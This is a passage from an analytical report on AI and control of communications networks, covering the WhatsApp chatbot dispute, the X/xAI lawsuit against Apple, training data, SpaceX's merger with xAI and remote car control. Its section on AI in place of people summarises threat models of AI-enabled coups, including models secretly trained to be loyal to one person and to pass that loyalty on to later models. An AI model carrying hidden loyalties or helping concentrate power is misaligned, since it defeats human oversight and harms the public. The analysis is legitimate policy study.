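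The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and issued its first formal charges in February. The charges covered the European Economic Area except Italy, which already had its own order, according to SCL's *European Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*. In March Meta offered paid access in Europe too, and in May it added one free month, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore the free access that had existed before October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before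 under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, defended the order's speed in Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, arguing that the market might already have tipped towards one company by the time an ordinary case ended. She added that the order required no new engineering, since Meta only had to return to its earlier practice. Returning to that practice also spared the Commission from calculating a fair price, which American judges have said they are bad at doing.

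Meta replied that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. This is Meta's best argument, because free access makes sense to keep rivals in the market during an investigation but would be harder to justify permanently if chatbots impose real costs on WhatsApp. In its full decision, the Commission rejected the claim that technical pressure justified excluding rival chatbots, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

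The legal dispute is about how much rivals must prove. Under the *Android Auto* judgment, they need not show that a platform is indispensable if its owner developed it for others to use, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* applies that reasoning to WhatsApp. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* adds that an abuse is easier to establish because Meta withdrew access it had once allowed. The law firm still expects the final decision to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is necessary for AI assistants or merely useful. It also says the Digital Markets Act did not help because its messaging rule covers competing messaging services, not AI assistants.

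Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, which represents the company. Meta has some grounds for hope, because when the Commission imposed a similar interim order on IMS Health, a data company, in 2001, the court suspended it within months.

The ban remains wherever authorities have not intervened. On 4 December 2026, Meta gave Twin, a Paris start-up with an assistant on WhatsApp, 30 days to stop sending ordinary replies outside the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil, according to *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp* (Faisal, 2026). Twin's chief executive published the email and accused Meta of being afraid to compete. After 4 January 2027, users will therefore be able to keep messaging Twin in Paris but not in New York.

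An American lawsuit over the ban would be hard to win. Like the defendant in *Aspen*, Meta ended an arrangement it had chosen to enter, but the service was free, so Meta did not turn away a paying customer. A chatbot company would have a better claim if it had offered to pay what other businesses pay for messages and Meta had still refused.

### The lawsuit over ChatGPT on the iPhone

Musk's companies have made the opposite complaint, that another company's platform shut them out. Since late 2024, Apple's assistant Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT. In August 2025, X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They alleged that the two companies had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

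In their complaint, the companies described ChatGPT as the only chatbot built into the iPhone. They argued that this gave OpenAI users and questions that no competitor could match, and that OpenAI could use the questions to improve its model. They also accused Apple of ranking Grok unfairly in its App Store. Apple, they argued, wanted to hold back "super apps", which combine messaging, payments and AI and might make people less dependent on an iPhone.

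Apple and OpenAI responded that their agreement was not exclusive and that anyone could install Grok. Apple had also said that OpenAI would not store questions from people who used ChatGPT through Siri without logging in, which would limit what OpenAI could learn from those questions. In January 2026 Apple announced that a new version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI had exclusive access to the iPhone, although it did not help Grok.

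In late 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case. X and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) settled with Apple in September 2026, but their case against OpenAI continues, as Katz (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. The settlement terms are secret, and the court refused to let OpenAI see them because they were not relevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A jury is due to hear the case in March 2027, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻.

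In Texas, SpaceX's lawyers argue that a separate app is a poor substitute for a place inside the iPhone. By that reasoning, ChatGPT is at a disadvantage on SpaceX's own network, X, where Grok is the assistant beneath every post. Meta, by contrast, has told regulators that separate apps are good enough for its rivals. If a jury found that built-in placement can unlawfully exclude rivals, other AI companies could use that argument against SpaceX. But a court would first ask how much market power each platform has, and X is much easier to avoid than a phone's operating system or, in Brazil, WhatsApp.

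### Platform data and AI training

An AI developer can use a social network's old posts to teach a model language and facts, and new posts to let a chatbot answer questions about events that happened minutes ago. It can also learn which answers people find useful from their likes, replies and corrections, and from the questions they ask a built-in assistant.

X has made its posts harder for others to get. In 2023 it ended free bulk access and began charging large customers about $42,000 a month or more. In June 2025, soon after the merger with xAI, it barred those customers from using posts to train general-purpose models. A competitor can therefore pay to analyse posts on X but may not use them to build a rival to Grok. Other networks sell AI developers access to their posts. Reddit, for example, licenses its posts to Google, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and to OpenAI.

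Competitors can also scrape public pages, which means collecting them with automated software. X sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, and in May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the original complaint. He reasoned that X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belongs to its users. The ruling helps scrapers in court, but X can still use technical measures to block them, and it shows very little to visitors who have not logged in. Scrapers also can't see which posts people lingered on or what they asked Grok in private.

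Meta trains its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It says it does not train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta AI. Meta cannot read personal messages on WhatsApp because they are encrypted, but it does receive what people type to Meta AI. The 2025 terms restrict what other AI companies can learn from WhatsApp. A business may hire an outside AI company to answer its customers, but it may not let that company use the messages to improve the company's general models, even in anonymous form. The business can use the messages only to adapt a model for its own exclusive use. This rule protects customers' privacy, but it also keeps a large supply of real conversations from Meta's competitors.

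Privacy law limits the owners too. In August 2024, after Ireland's data protection regulator went to court, X agreed to stop using some European users' posts to train Grok. The regulator opened a wider inquiry in April 2025. Meta delayed training on Europeans' posts for about a year and began in May 2025, after giving people a way to object. These rules reduce an owner's advantage in Europe, but they don't give competitors any of the data.

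It is unclear how much the data helps an AI developer. Grok has had access to X's posts since its launch, yet several rival assistants get more web visits. OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without owning a large social network. Posts are probably most useful for questions about news and public opinion, and much less useful for programming or mathematics, where a developer can check answers automatically. Posts can also make a model worse, as xAI found in July 2025 when Grok began to repeat views from extremist posts in its input.

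## Whether AI makes control of networks more dangerous

Network owners could read messages, hold back competitors and disconnect customers long before anyone built a chatbot. Anyone who thinks that AI makes this power more dangerous has to defend four claims:

1. A few hubs carry so much communication that whoever controls them can watch other people or cut them off.
2. A few companies control the most capable AI, and some of them also own hubs.
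3. Capable AI frees an owner from limits on what it can do, above all the need for other people's help.
4. Competitors, governments and courts cannot correct the owner in time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not prove a permanent loss of control. Anyone who predicts such a loss also has to explain why the available corrections would fail.

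### Hubs

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a new member usually gains most by joining the network that already has the most members. One of its examples is SWIFT, the system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that founded it wanted a faster and safer way to send messages, but they also created something that governments could use against an enemy's banks.

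A state that controls a hub can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can observe every inmate. It can also shut an opponent out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, a state needs authority over the hub and laws that let it give the order. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT traffic and cut opponents off from the network. On the internet, the United States could collect information but had no legal means of making companies disconnect another country.

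A company that owns a hub does not need such a law, because its terms of service usually let it disconnect customers. Farrell and Newman's original theory was about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition that any "actor" can exploit. Farrell and Newman (2023), in *What Happens When Tech Bros Run National Security?*, apply the idea to companies themselves, using Starlink as an example.

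Undersea cables carry 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic, according to Farrell and Newman, so Starlink is not a hub for the whole internet. But it is a chokepoint where people have no other good connection, such as in a trench or a remote clinic, and its owner has great power there with or without AI.

Losing a connection can do far more harm than paying more for it. The economist Akimitsu (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that if an input makes up a share *θ* of a customer's costs, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises those costs by about *θ* per cent. He applies this rule to minerals, but it also fits networks. If a hospital spends 0.5 per cent of its budget on satellite internet, a doubling of the price raises its costs by only 0.5 per cent, whereas losing the connection may leave its doctors unable to open patients' records.

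A duty to serve everyone can make a hub more powerful. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly, and SWIFT had to open its network to more institutions. More of them joined and came to depend on it. The duty stopped SWIFT from refusing them, but it also meant that more institutions could be harmed if a government ordered SWIFT to cut them off.

### How concentrated AI is

Training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving each additional customer costs much less. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $20 a year to serve. A developer with 10 million customers has to charge each of them $120 to recover its costs in a year, while one with 100 million can charge $30. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which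 one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition among weaker models, and thought developers would want to combine with companies that hold large stores of data, as xAI later did with X.

The monopoly has not formed. INET's *Neural Network Effects* (2024), a summary of the two economists' later work, counted at least 14 companies in the frontier market in October 2024. In *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra described "fierce competition" but still thought that economies of scale might concentrate the market later.

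Akimitsu's figures are the best recent evidence of competition. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 28, 21 and 14 per cent of the cloud market, and 28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421, close to Akimitsu's figure of 1,410. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly the same as a market split equally among nine companies. The supply of advanced chips is far more concentrated. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so even the largest AI developers depend on chokepoints they do not own.

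The score for models probably understates how tied most people are to one company. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that offers many competing models, so its users are likely to find switching easier than most people do. The index also treats each market separately, so neither score reflects that Google owns both a cloud business and a model business.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned about this overlap. They divide the industry into chips, clouds, models and applications, and argue that a newcomer may have to enter several of these markets at once to compete with a company that owns them all. An owner can also use one business to protect another. In 2023, for example, Microsoft threatened to stop licensing its search data to search engines that used it to train competing AI models. Narechania and Sitaraman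 accept that combining these businesses can improve the products, and that an owner's technical reasons are hard to separate from its commercial ones.

Even if a few companies dominated AI, they would not necessarily own the most important networks. OpenAI and Anthropic own no large network. SpaceX owns Starlink, which many customers cannot easily replace, but its AI assistant is less popular. Google comes closest to having both a popular assistant and a network that is hard to replace, but its users can leave most of its networks more easily than a soldier can leave Starlink.

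### AI in place of people

The argument that AI removes limits on an owner comes mainly from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Its starting point is that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or tell others about it. The report describes three ways AI could weaken that check, all of which require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025.

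A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion artificial workers. This estimate is rough, but even a million workers would be a larger staff than most governments and companies have.

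A developer could also train an AI system to be secretly loyal to one person. The system would behave normally until it had a chance to help that person, and if it helped build later models, it could train them to have the same loyalty. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that such deception was still easy to discover, and that nobody could build it into a major product without coworkers noticing.

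The third danger is that a few people keep the strongest systems for themselves. According to Davidson and colleagues, each year the cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold, while the computing needed to match an existing model falls by two-thirds. If the price of computing stayed the same, a model that cost $100 million could be matched two years later for about $11 million, but a new frontier model would then cost $625 million. Fewer competitors can therefore afford to build the next model, even though they can soon match the last one. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence, including a rise in the number of organisations that train models close to the frontier.

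In 2026 Anthropic initially released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that other developers will soon have similar models. If so, exclusive access will not last long, but small groups will find it easier to attack important computer systems.

Most of these steps do not require a communications network. The last column of the table applies the argument to a network owner.

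| Step | What it requires | What a network would add |
|---|---|---|
| Replace staff with obedient AI | Computing, and authority over the organisation | Nothing, unless the staff run the network |
| Hide a loyalty in AI systems | Control of their training | A way to send them orders after other people have installed them |
| Keep the strongest AI for a few people | Control of the model and its computers | Very little |
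| Seize power with military AI | AI weapons already in service | The ability to cut off opposing commanders |
| Stay in power | Loyal forces, and information about opponents | Surveillance, and control over how opponents communicate |

A network would therefore help most at the end, when someone was already trying to take or keep power. A later definition of extreme concentration of power, by Stead and Hobbs and cited in *PowerBench* (2026), also separates these stages. Its three parts are acquiring power, disempowering others, and making the new arrangement last.

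### Four links between AI and networks

AI and network ownership could reinforce each other in ways that fall well short of a coup. The evidence is uneven.

Some network owners have already used their networks to favor their own AI. X introduced Grok to its users before competitors could reach them, and Meta shut competitors out of WhatsApp. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, warned that established companies could use "distribution chokepoints" to squeeze new AI developers. The X and Meta cases involve consumer products, though, and there is no public evidence that a network owner has kept a much stronger model for itself and used it to control customers.

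The kind of AI-run network that Davidson and colleagues fear is hypothetical. Software already assigns Starlink users to satellites, but people still decide whom to exclude. Reuters reported that staff carried out Musk's order to cut service at Kherson, so having people involved was a weak safeguard. But people who knew of the order later spoke to reporters. If an AI system had carried it out, there might have been nobody to object or to describe it afterwards.

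AI could also make such an order easier to investigate, if it kept complete records that the owner could not erase. The AI might also refuse the order. Anthropic's policies forbid helping anyone to concentrate power illegitimately, and *PowerBench* tests how much help models give to users who want to shift power. But an owner that trains its own AI can decide what it will refuse, so refusal is a better safeguard against customers than against the owner.

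There is only partial evidence that governments use AI for mass surveillance. A government can collect far more phone calls than its staff can hear. Listening to a million hours of calls would take about 560 people a full year, at 1,800 working hours each. AI can transcribe the calls and pick out a few for people to check. Microsoft's Israeli military customer reportedly had both stored phone calls and AI services, but that does not prove how it used the AI. In that case Microsoft, which owned the cloud, limited the surveillance rather than carrying it out.

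An owner that puts an AI assistant inside an encrypted app gets a new source of conversations it can read, because people often tell a chatbot things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. This is true even though AI does not remove the protection of encryption.

There is also only partial evidence that a company gains bargaining power over a state that needs both its network and its AI. Ukraine's dependence on Starlink is well documented, and Narechania and Sitaraman describe cloud owners as "mission-critical" suppliers to the American government and military. SpaceX sells governments both satellite links and Grok. But nobody has produced evidence that a company threatened to withdraw its AI to win a dispute about its network, or the reverse.

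Selling both products does not always add to a company's leverage. If an army's AI works only over one company's satellites, that company can already stop the AI by cutting the link, so owning the AI as well adds little to its threat. Joint ownership matters more if the army could cope with losing either product but not both. Its planners might work by hand while the AI was down, or use the AI on local computers while the satellites were down. If they lost both at once, they might have no time to do the work by hand and no link to call for help. A government could reduce this risk by buying the two products from different companies, even if neither company faced much competition.

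### Who could stop an owner

Control of a network was dangerous before AI. Before the First World War, Britain had a near-monopoly over the communications that supported international trade, and it planned to use that position to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany tried to escape British control of undersea cables by developing wireless. The outage at Kherson happened before Musk founded xAI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats control of critical infrastructure as a form of physical power, and says AI's most obvious influence so far is on what people believe and how they interpret events. Whoever controls a network can disconnect people without AI. AI makes more difference to surveillance, because a shortage of people to read or listen used to protect most of the population.

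Governments can also compel companies. *Choke Points* (Farrell and Newman, 2020) describes how the United States coerced technology companies into helping with surveillance. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, called it "a home game for us". Brazil made Starlink block X within days, and the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp. These cases are strong evidence that AI companies are not yet beyond the reach of governments.

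But governments differ greatly in what they can compel companies to do. The United States can prosecute SpaceX's executives, while Ukraine, which had far more to lose from an outage, could not. A company may also become harder to regulate as it grows. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will use their wealth to lobby against restrictions, and perhaps their own AI to influence the public. The only evidence it cites for the second prediction is a case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Still, an AI company that owned a social network could easily distribute such material, and the experiments on X's feed show that the way posts are ranked can shift some political opinions.

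Even a government that can control the owner may not use that control well. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state and company executives among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A president who could give orders to every AI developer and network owner would have more power than any one of those companies has now.

For that reason, some independence for private owners is valuable, as when Starlink served Iranians during their government's blackout. Davidson and colleagues want several independent organisations to have access to powerful AI, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that no single person can control it all. They warn against merging AI developers into one government project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

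Whether a private owner protects or endangers people depends partly on what those people can do when they disagree with the owner. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which examines human rights in the European Union, finds concentrated power most troubling when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or get the decision reviewed. The troops at Kherson could not do any of these things in time, whereas someone who dislikes Grok's answers can switch to another chatbot within a minute.

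An owner's willingness to resist a government also depends on what the owner would lose. Microsoft could restrict services to one Israeli unit and keep its other work for the country. A company that relied on one government for launch contracts, satellite customers and AI sales would risk much more by refusing an order, and both the company and the government would know this.

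## SpaceX after its merger with xAI

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, which owned both Grok and X. The purchase put a satellite network, a social network and a frontier AI developer inside one company. Elon Musk already controlled all three, so the purchase had more effect on their finances than on who ran them. SpaceX's other shareholders now share in xAI's losses and debts, and Starlink's profits can fund Grok without a contract between two companies.

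### The price and the debts

The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). These figures come from people who knew the terms, because SpaceX's announcement gave no price. xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). That gave them about a fifth of the combined company.

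Musk was on both sides of the deal, so the other shareholders had reason to ask whether the price was fair. The best check is the prices investors had recently paid for shares in each company. In December 2025 a sale of insiders' shares valued SpaceX at about $800 billion, and in January a funding round reportedly valued xAI at about $230 billion. The merger raised SpaceX's valuation by 25 per cent and xAI's by only 9 per cent, which favoured SpaceX's shareholders. But xAI's January price was not wholly independent of Musk, because his company Tesla had supplied $2 billion of the $20 billion raised (Fortune, 2026).

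Some xAI executives could take cash instead of SpaceX shares, at about $75.46 per xAI share, according to domain-b's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record-Setting $1.25 Trillion Deal*. That price implies a value of about $527 for each SpaceX share, or $105 after SpaceX split each share into five in May. SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 in June, so an investor who had taken shares was by then about 28 per cent better off than an executive who had taken cash.

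Musk's stated reason for the merger was computing in orbit. "In the long term, space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale," he said, as quoted in ICTbusiness' *Musk Consolidates Assets; SpaceX Acquires xAI*. The accounts suggest a more immediate reason: xAI was losing billions of dollars a year, while SpaceX had a profitable satellite business and was about to sell shares.

xAI and X also brought debts with them. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion by the spring, much of it at variable interest rates, after it drew a short-term "bridge" loan in March, as Dave Smith reported for Moneywise. About $20 billion of the money from the share sale was to repay bridge loans connected with xAI and X, according to iTiger's *Six Hidden Risks in SpaceX's Record-Breaking $1.75 Trillion IPO Prospectus*. iTiger, a broker, compared this to a bailout and called the debts Musk's personal ones. That goes too far,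 because the companies had borrowed most of the money themselves. However, people who bought SpaceX shares in June did help pay off debts from businesses that SpaceX had not owned in January, and Musk was the largest owner of those businesses.

### Why regulators probably got no advance notice

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. In early February 2026 the law generally covered deals worth more than about $126 million. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more documents.

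The rules exempt a deal in which the same person controls both companies. A person controls a corporation by holding at least half of its voting securities or by having the contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors. Holdings of voting securities are measured by votes, so someone who owns 30 per cent of the shares but casts 60 per cent of the votes has control.

Musk clearly passed this test at SpaceX. His position at xAI is less certain, because outside estimates put his share at about half and xAI did not publish his voting power. The best evidence that he also passed it at xAI is an accounting note in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX combined its past results with those of xAI and X because the mergers were "between entities under common control". Accountants normally use that phrase when one person holds more than half the votes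 in each company, but they also accept some voting agreements that the notification rules might treat differently, so the note is not conclusive. The timing is also consistent with an exemption. Reuters first reported the deal in the last week of January, and it took effect on the day SpaceX announced it. Notification filings are confidential, so the companies could have filed weeks earlier, but they probably did not have to file.

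The exemption makes sense for most reorganisations, because combining two companies that one person already runs usually removes no competition. The government can also still sue to undo an exempt merger. But the same reasoning covers xAI's purchase of X in 2025, so a social network, an AI developer and a satellite network came together in two deals, probably without a waiting period for either agency to study them.

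### Who controls SpaceX

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each in its initial public offering, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The sale raised $75 billion, and Musk kept firm control of the company.

Musk has enough votes to choose every SpaceX director. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and their holders separately elect 51 per cent of the board, rounded up, which is five directors on a board of nine. All shareholders vote together to elect the others. According to investingLive (2026), the May filing showed that Musk held 12.3 per cent of Class A and 93.6 per cent of Class B, giving him 85.1 per cent of the votes. SpaceX expected the share sale to reduce that to about 82.4 per cent.

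Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that become fully his only if he meets certain targets. Semafor reported that one target is a colony of a million people on Mars, for which he would get a billion shares.

Musk could also sell most of his shares and keep control of the board. A Class B share normally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, so the number of Class B shares would fall as he sold. investingLive's percentages imply that other people's Class B shares make up about 3 per cent of the company. As long as Musk held more Class B shares than they did, he would still elect the majority of directors.

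Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so other investors cannot replace the person who decides where Starlink works. Before the listing, a group of fund overseers complained that he could be fired only if he voted against himself (Fortune, 2026). They also objected that other shareholders would carry most of the economic risk with little say. In SpaceX's defence, buyers knew the terms, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold similar shares. Founder control can also protect expensive projects that take years to pay off, as reusable rockets did.

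Because Musk has more than half the votes, Nasdaq treats SpaceX as a "controlled company". SpaceX therefore does not need a mostly independent board, or independent committees to set pay and nominate directors, but it must still have an independent audit committee.

### Conflicts of interest and government customers

Musk also runs Tesla and is involved in the brain-implant company Neuralink and the tunnelling firm The Boring Company. SpaceX's charter lets him own competing businesses, and he has no duty to bring SpaceX every opportunity he comes across. The company told investors that he might send an acquisition or a new technology to one of his other companies instead.

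Tesla shareholders sued Musk over a similar conflict when Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar company that he chaired and his cousins had founded. In 2022 a Delaware judge found the price fair, but also found that Musk had been more involved in the deal than he should have been. Such a lawsuit on behalf of SpaceX would be much harder to bring. The plaintiffs would together need to hold 3 per cent of the shares, a stake worth more than $50 billion at the listing's valuation of about $1.75 trillion. Alphabet is one of the few outside shareholders that could qualify alone. Plaintiffs would also have to prove something like fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

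The US government has a different kind of influence, as a major customer. Federal agencies supplied roughly a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, or about $3.7 billion of the $18.67 billion reported by Axios. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) points out that SpaceX lists, among its risks, the trouble that Musk's other activities could cause for this business, including his work for the Trump administration and the dispute in Brazil.

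The government depends on SpaceX at least as much. In 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. During a public quarrel in June 2025, President Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule that carries American astronauts. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and the main contracts survived. The episode is unusually direct evidence that the owner of critical infrastructure might use it in a personal dispute, and that mutual dependence can make both sides back down.

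### What the businesses already share

The merged businesses are already partly integrated. Grok is part of X and answers some of Starlink's customer-service questions, and SpaceX rents out computing capacity that xAI built. In January 2026, shortly before the merger, SpaceX changed Starlink's privacy policy so that it could train AI on customers' personal information unless they opted out. The policy change does not show what data SpaceX has used. Customers can opt out of the training, but those with no other internet provider cannot easily leave Starlink.

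SpaceX has also expanded the group by buying Cursor, the AI tool for programmers. In April 2026 it agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. Declining to buy it would have cost SpaceX up to $10 billion, including a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services, which gave it a strong reason to complete the purchase. The common-control exemption did not apply because Musk did not control Cursor. SpaceX was finishing the regulatory steps in August, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026).

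Cursor became popular partly because it let programmers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. SpaceX, its new owner, sells a competing model, Grok, and could make it the default or charge more for the alternatives. SpaceX told investors that it expected Cursor's records of prompts, corrections and design decisions to improve Grok. Those records could be especially useful if they show where programmers prefer a competitor's model.

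Competitors can respond by withdrawing their models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, a tool similar to Cursor, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its Claude models. Programmers can also switch tools fairly easily. Cursor is therefore a weaker chokepoint than a satellite network in a remote area, and SpaceX would reduce the value of its purchase if it drove customers away. The risk is greater for a company whose staff rely on Cursor every day and would be expensive to retrain.

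### Plans for a million computing satellites

On 25 November 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's request for up to a million satellites. The satellites, called Starmind, would carry AI chips and run on solar power. The full network would have about a hundred times as many satellites as Starlink had in March.

Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the deadlines. The last column shows how fast SpaceX would have to launch if it only just met each one.

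| Deadline | Satellites required | Average pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | — |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 a day |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 a day |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 a day |

These terms are easy to meet at first but almost impossible to meet later. SpaceX may not have to build the whole network, though, because an operator that misses such a deadline usually loses permission for the satellites it has not launched. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that SpaceX must also tell the FCC twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and taken out of service. The FCC approved only part of the application and postponed a decision on the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

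By SpaceX's own figures, the plan is a long way off. Its long-term goal is to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says would require lifting about a million tonnes annually. That is about 450 times the 2,213 tonnes it lifted in 2025. If each flight of its new Starship rocket carried 100 tonnes, it would need about 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. The company warned investors that orbital computing might never be commercially viable.

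Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed SpaceX's application, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Amazon and Viasat compete with Starlink, so they had a commercial motive. The astronomers said the satellites would undermine decades of public investment in telescopes. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space sustainability, had asked for a review of how the satellites would affect astronomy and how old ones burning up would affect the atmosphere. The FCC answered that the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. That may be correct, but the astronomers pointed out that no other licensing agency can consider their objections.

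The plan could give SpaceX more power over competing AI developers even if it builds only a fraction of the network. Nine companies were planning orbital data centres, according to Marcia Smith, and many of them may need SpaceX's rockets. SpaceX told investors that its launch business should let it start using the newest chips before competitors without such access. The FCC said in a February notice that the new satellites would communicate mainly by laser and could link to Starlink, which would give SpaceX an existing route to the ground. A competitor might have to buy both its launches and its data connection from SpaceX.

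SpaceX has so far carried competitors' satellites, including some for Amazon's internet network. That record is good evidence that it values launch customers. If SpaceX suddenly stopped, the record would also help a competitor's case against it in an American court under *Aspen*.

### Remote control of cars

Most new cars have a mobile connection, and many makers can change their cars' software through it. In 2017 Tesla temporarily increased the range of some cars in Florida to help their owners escape Hurricane Irma, by unlocking battery capacity that the cars' software had kept drivers from using. In 2023 Tesla sent new software to about two million cars in the United States to correct a safety problem with its driver-assistance system.

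A maker could use the same connection to reduce a car's range, disable its self-driving features, block it from fast chargers or, with suitable software, keep it from starting when parked. It could do this to one car or to all of its cars in a country. It can also collect the cars' locations and camera recordings. In 2023, former Tesla employees told Reuters that colleagues had shared private recordings from customers' cars.

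Deliberate shutdowns of cars are much harder to document than deliberate shutdowns of Starlink service. In September 2024 Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, accused Musk of remotely disabling Kadyrov's Tesla pickup truck. Kadyrov produced no public evidence, and an ordinary fault could have looked the same.

Owning a satellite network currently adds little to this control, because Teslas connect mainly over mobile networks and can drive without a connection. If SpaceX and Tesla built Starlink into the cars, Tesla could reach them in places without mobile coverage, and a driver could lose both the car's connection and some of its features over a single dispute.

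Google's parent, Alphabet, controls Waymo, which runs its own fleet of driverless taxis. The cars can request advice from remote staff. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and so many cars requested confirmation at once that some stopped and blocked streets. Waymo suspended its service that evening. The stoppage was unintentional, but it showed how a shared dependence on remote staff can stop many vehicles together. Waymo can also refuse to serve a passenger or a neighbourhood. A passenger can usually find another ride, whereas a Tesla owner whose car will not start has lost the use of their own property.

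Google reaches more cars through Android Automotive, an operating system that General Motors, Volvo and others use for the dashboard. That gives Google influence over maps, apps and voice assistants, but the carmaker normally keeps control of the brakes and steering.

### The connected-vehicle rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting car sales because of who might access the cars remotely. Starting with the 2027 model year, it bans the sale of new passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian software that connects a car to the outside world or drives it without a person. A ban on Chinese and Russian connection hardware follows for the 2030 model year. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also cannot sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

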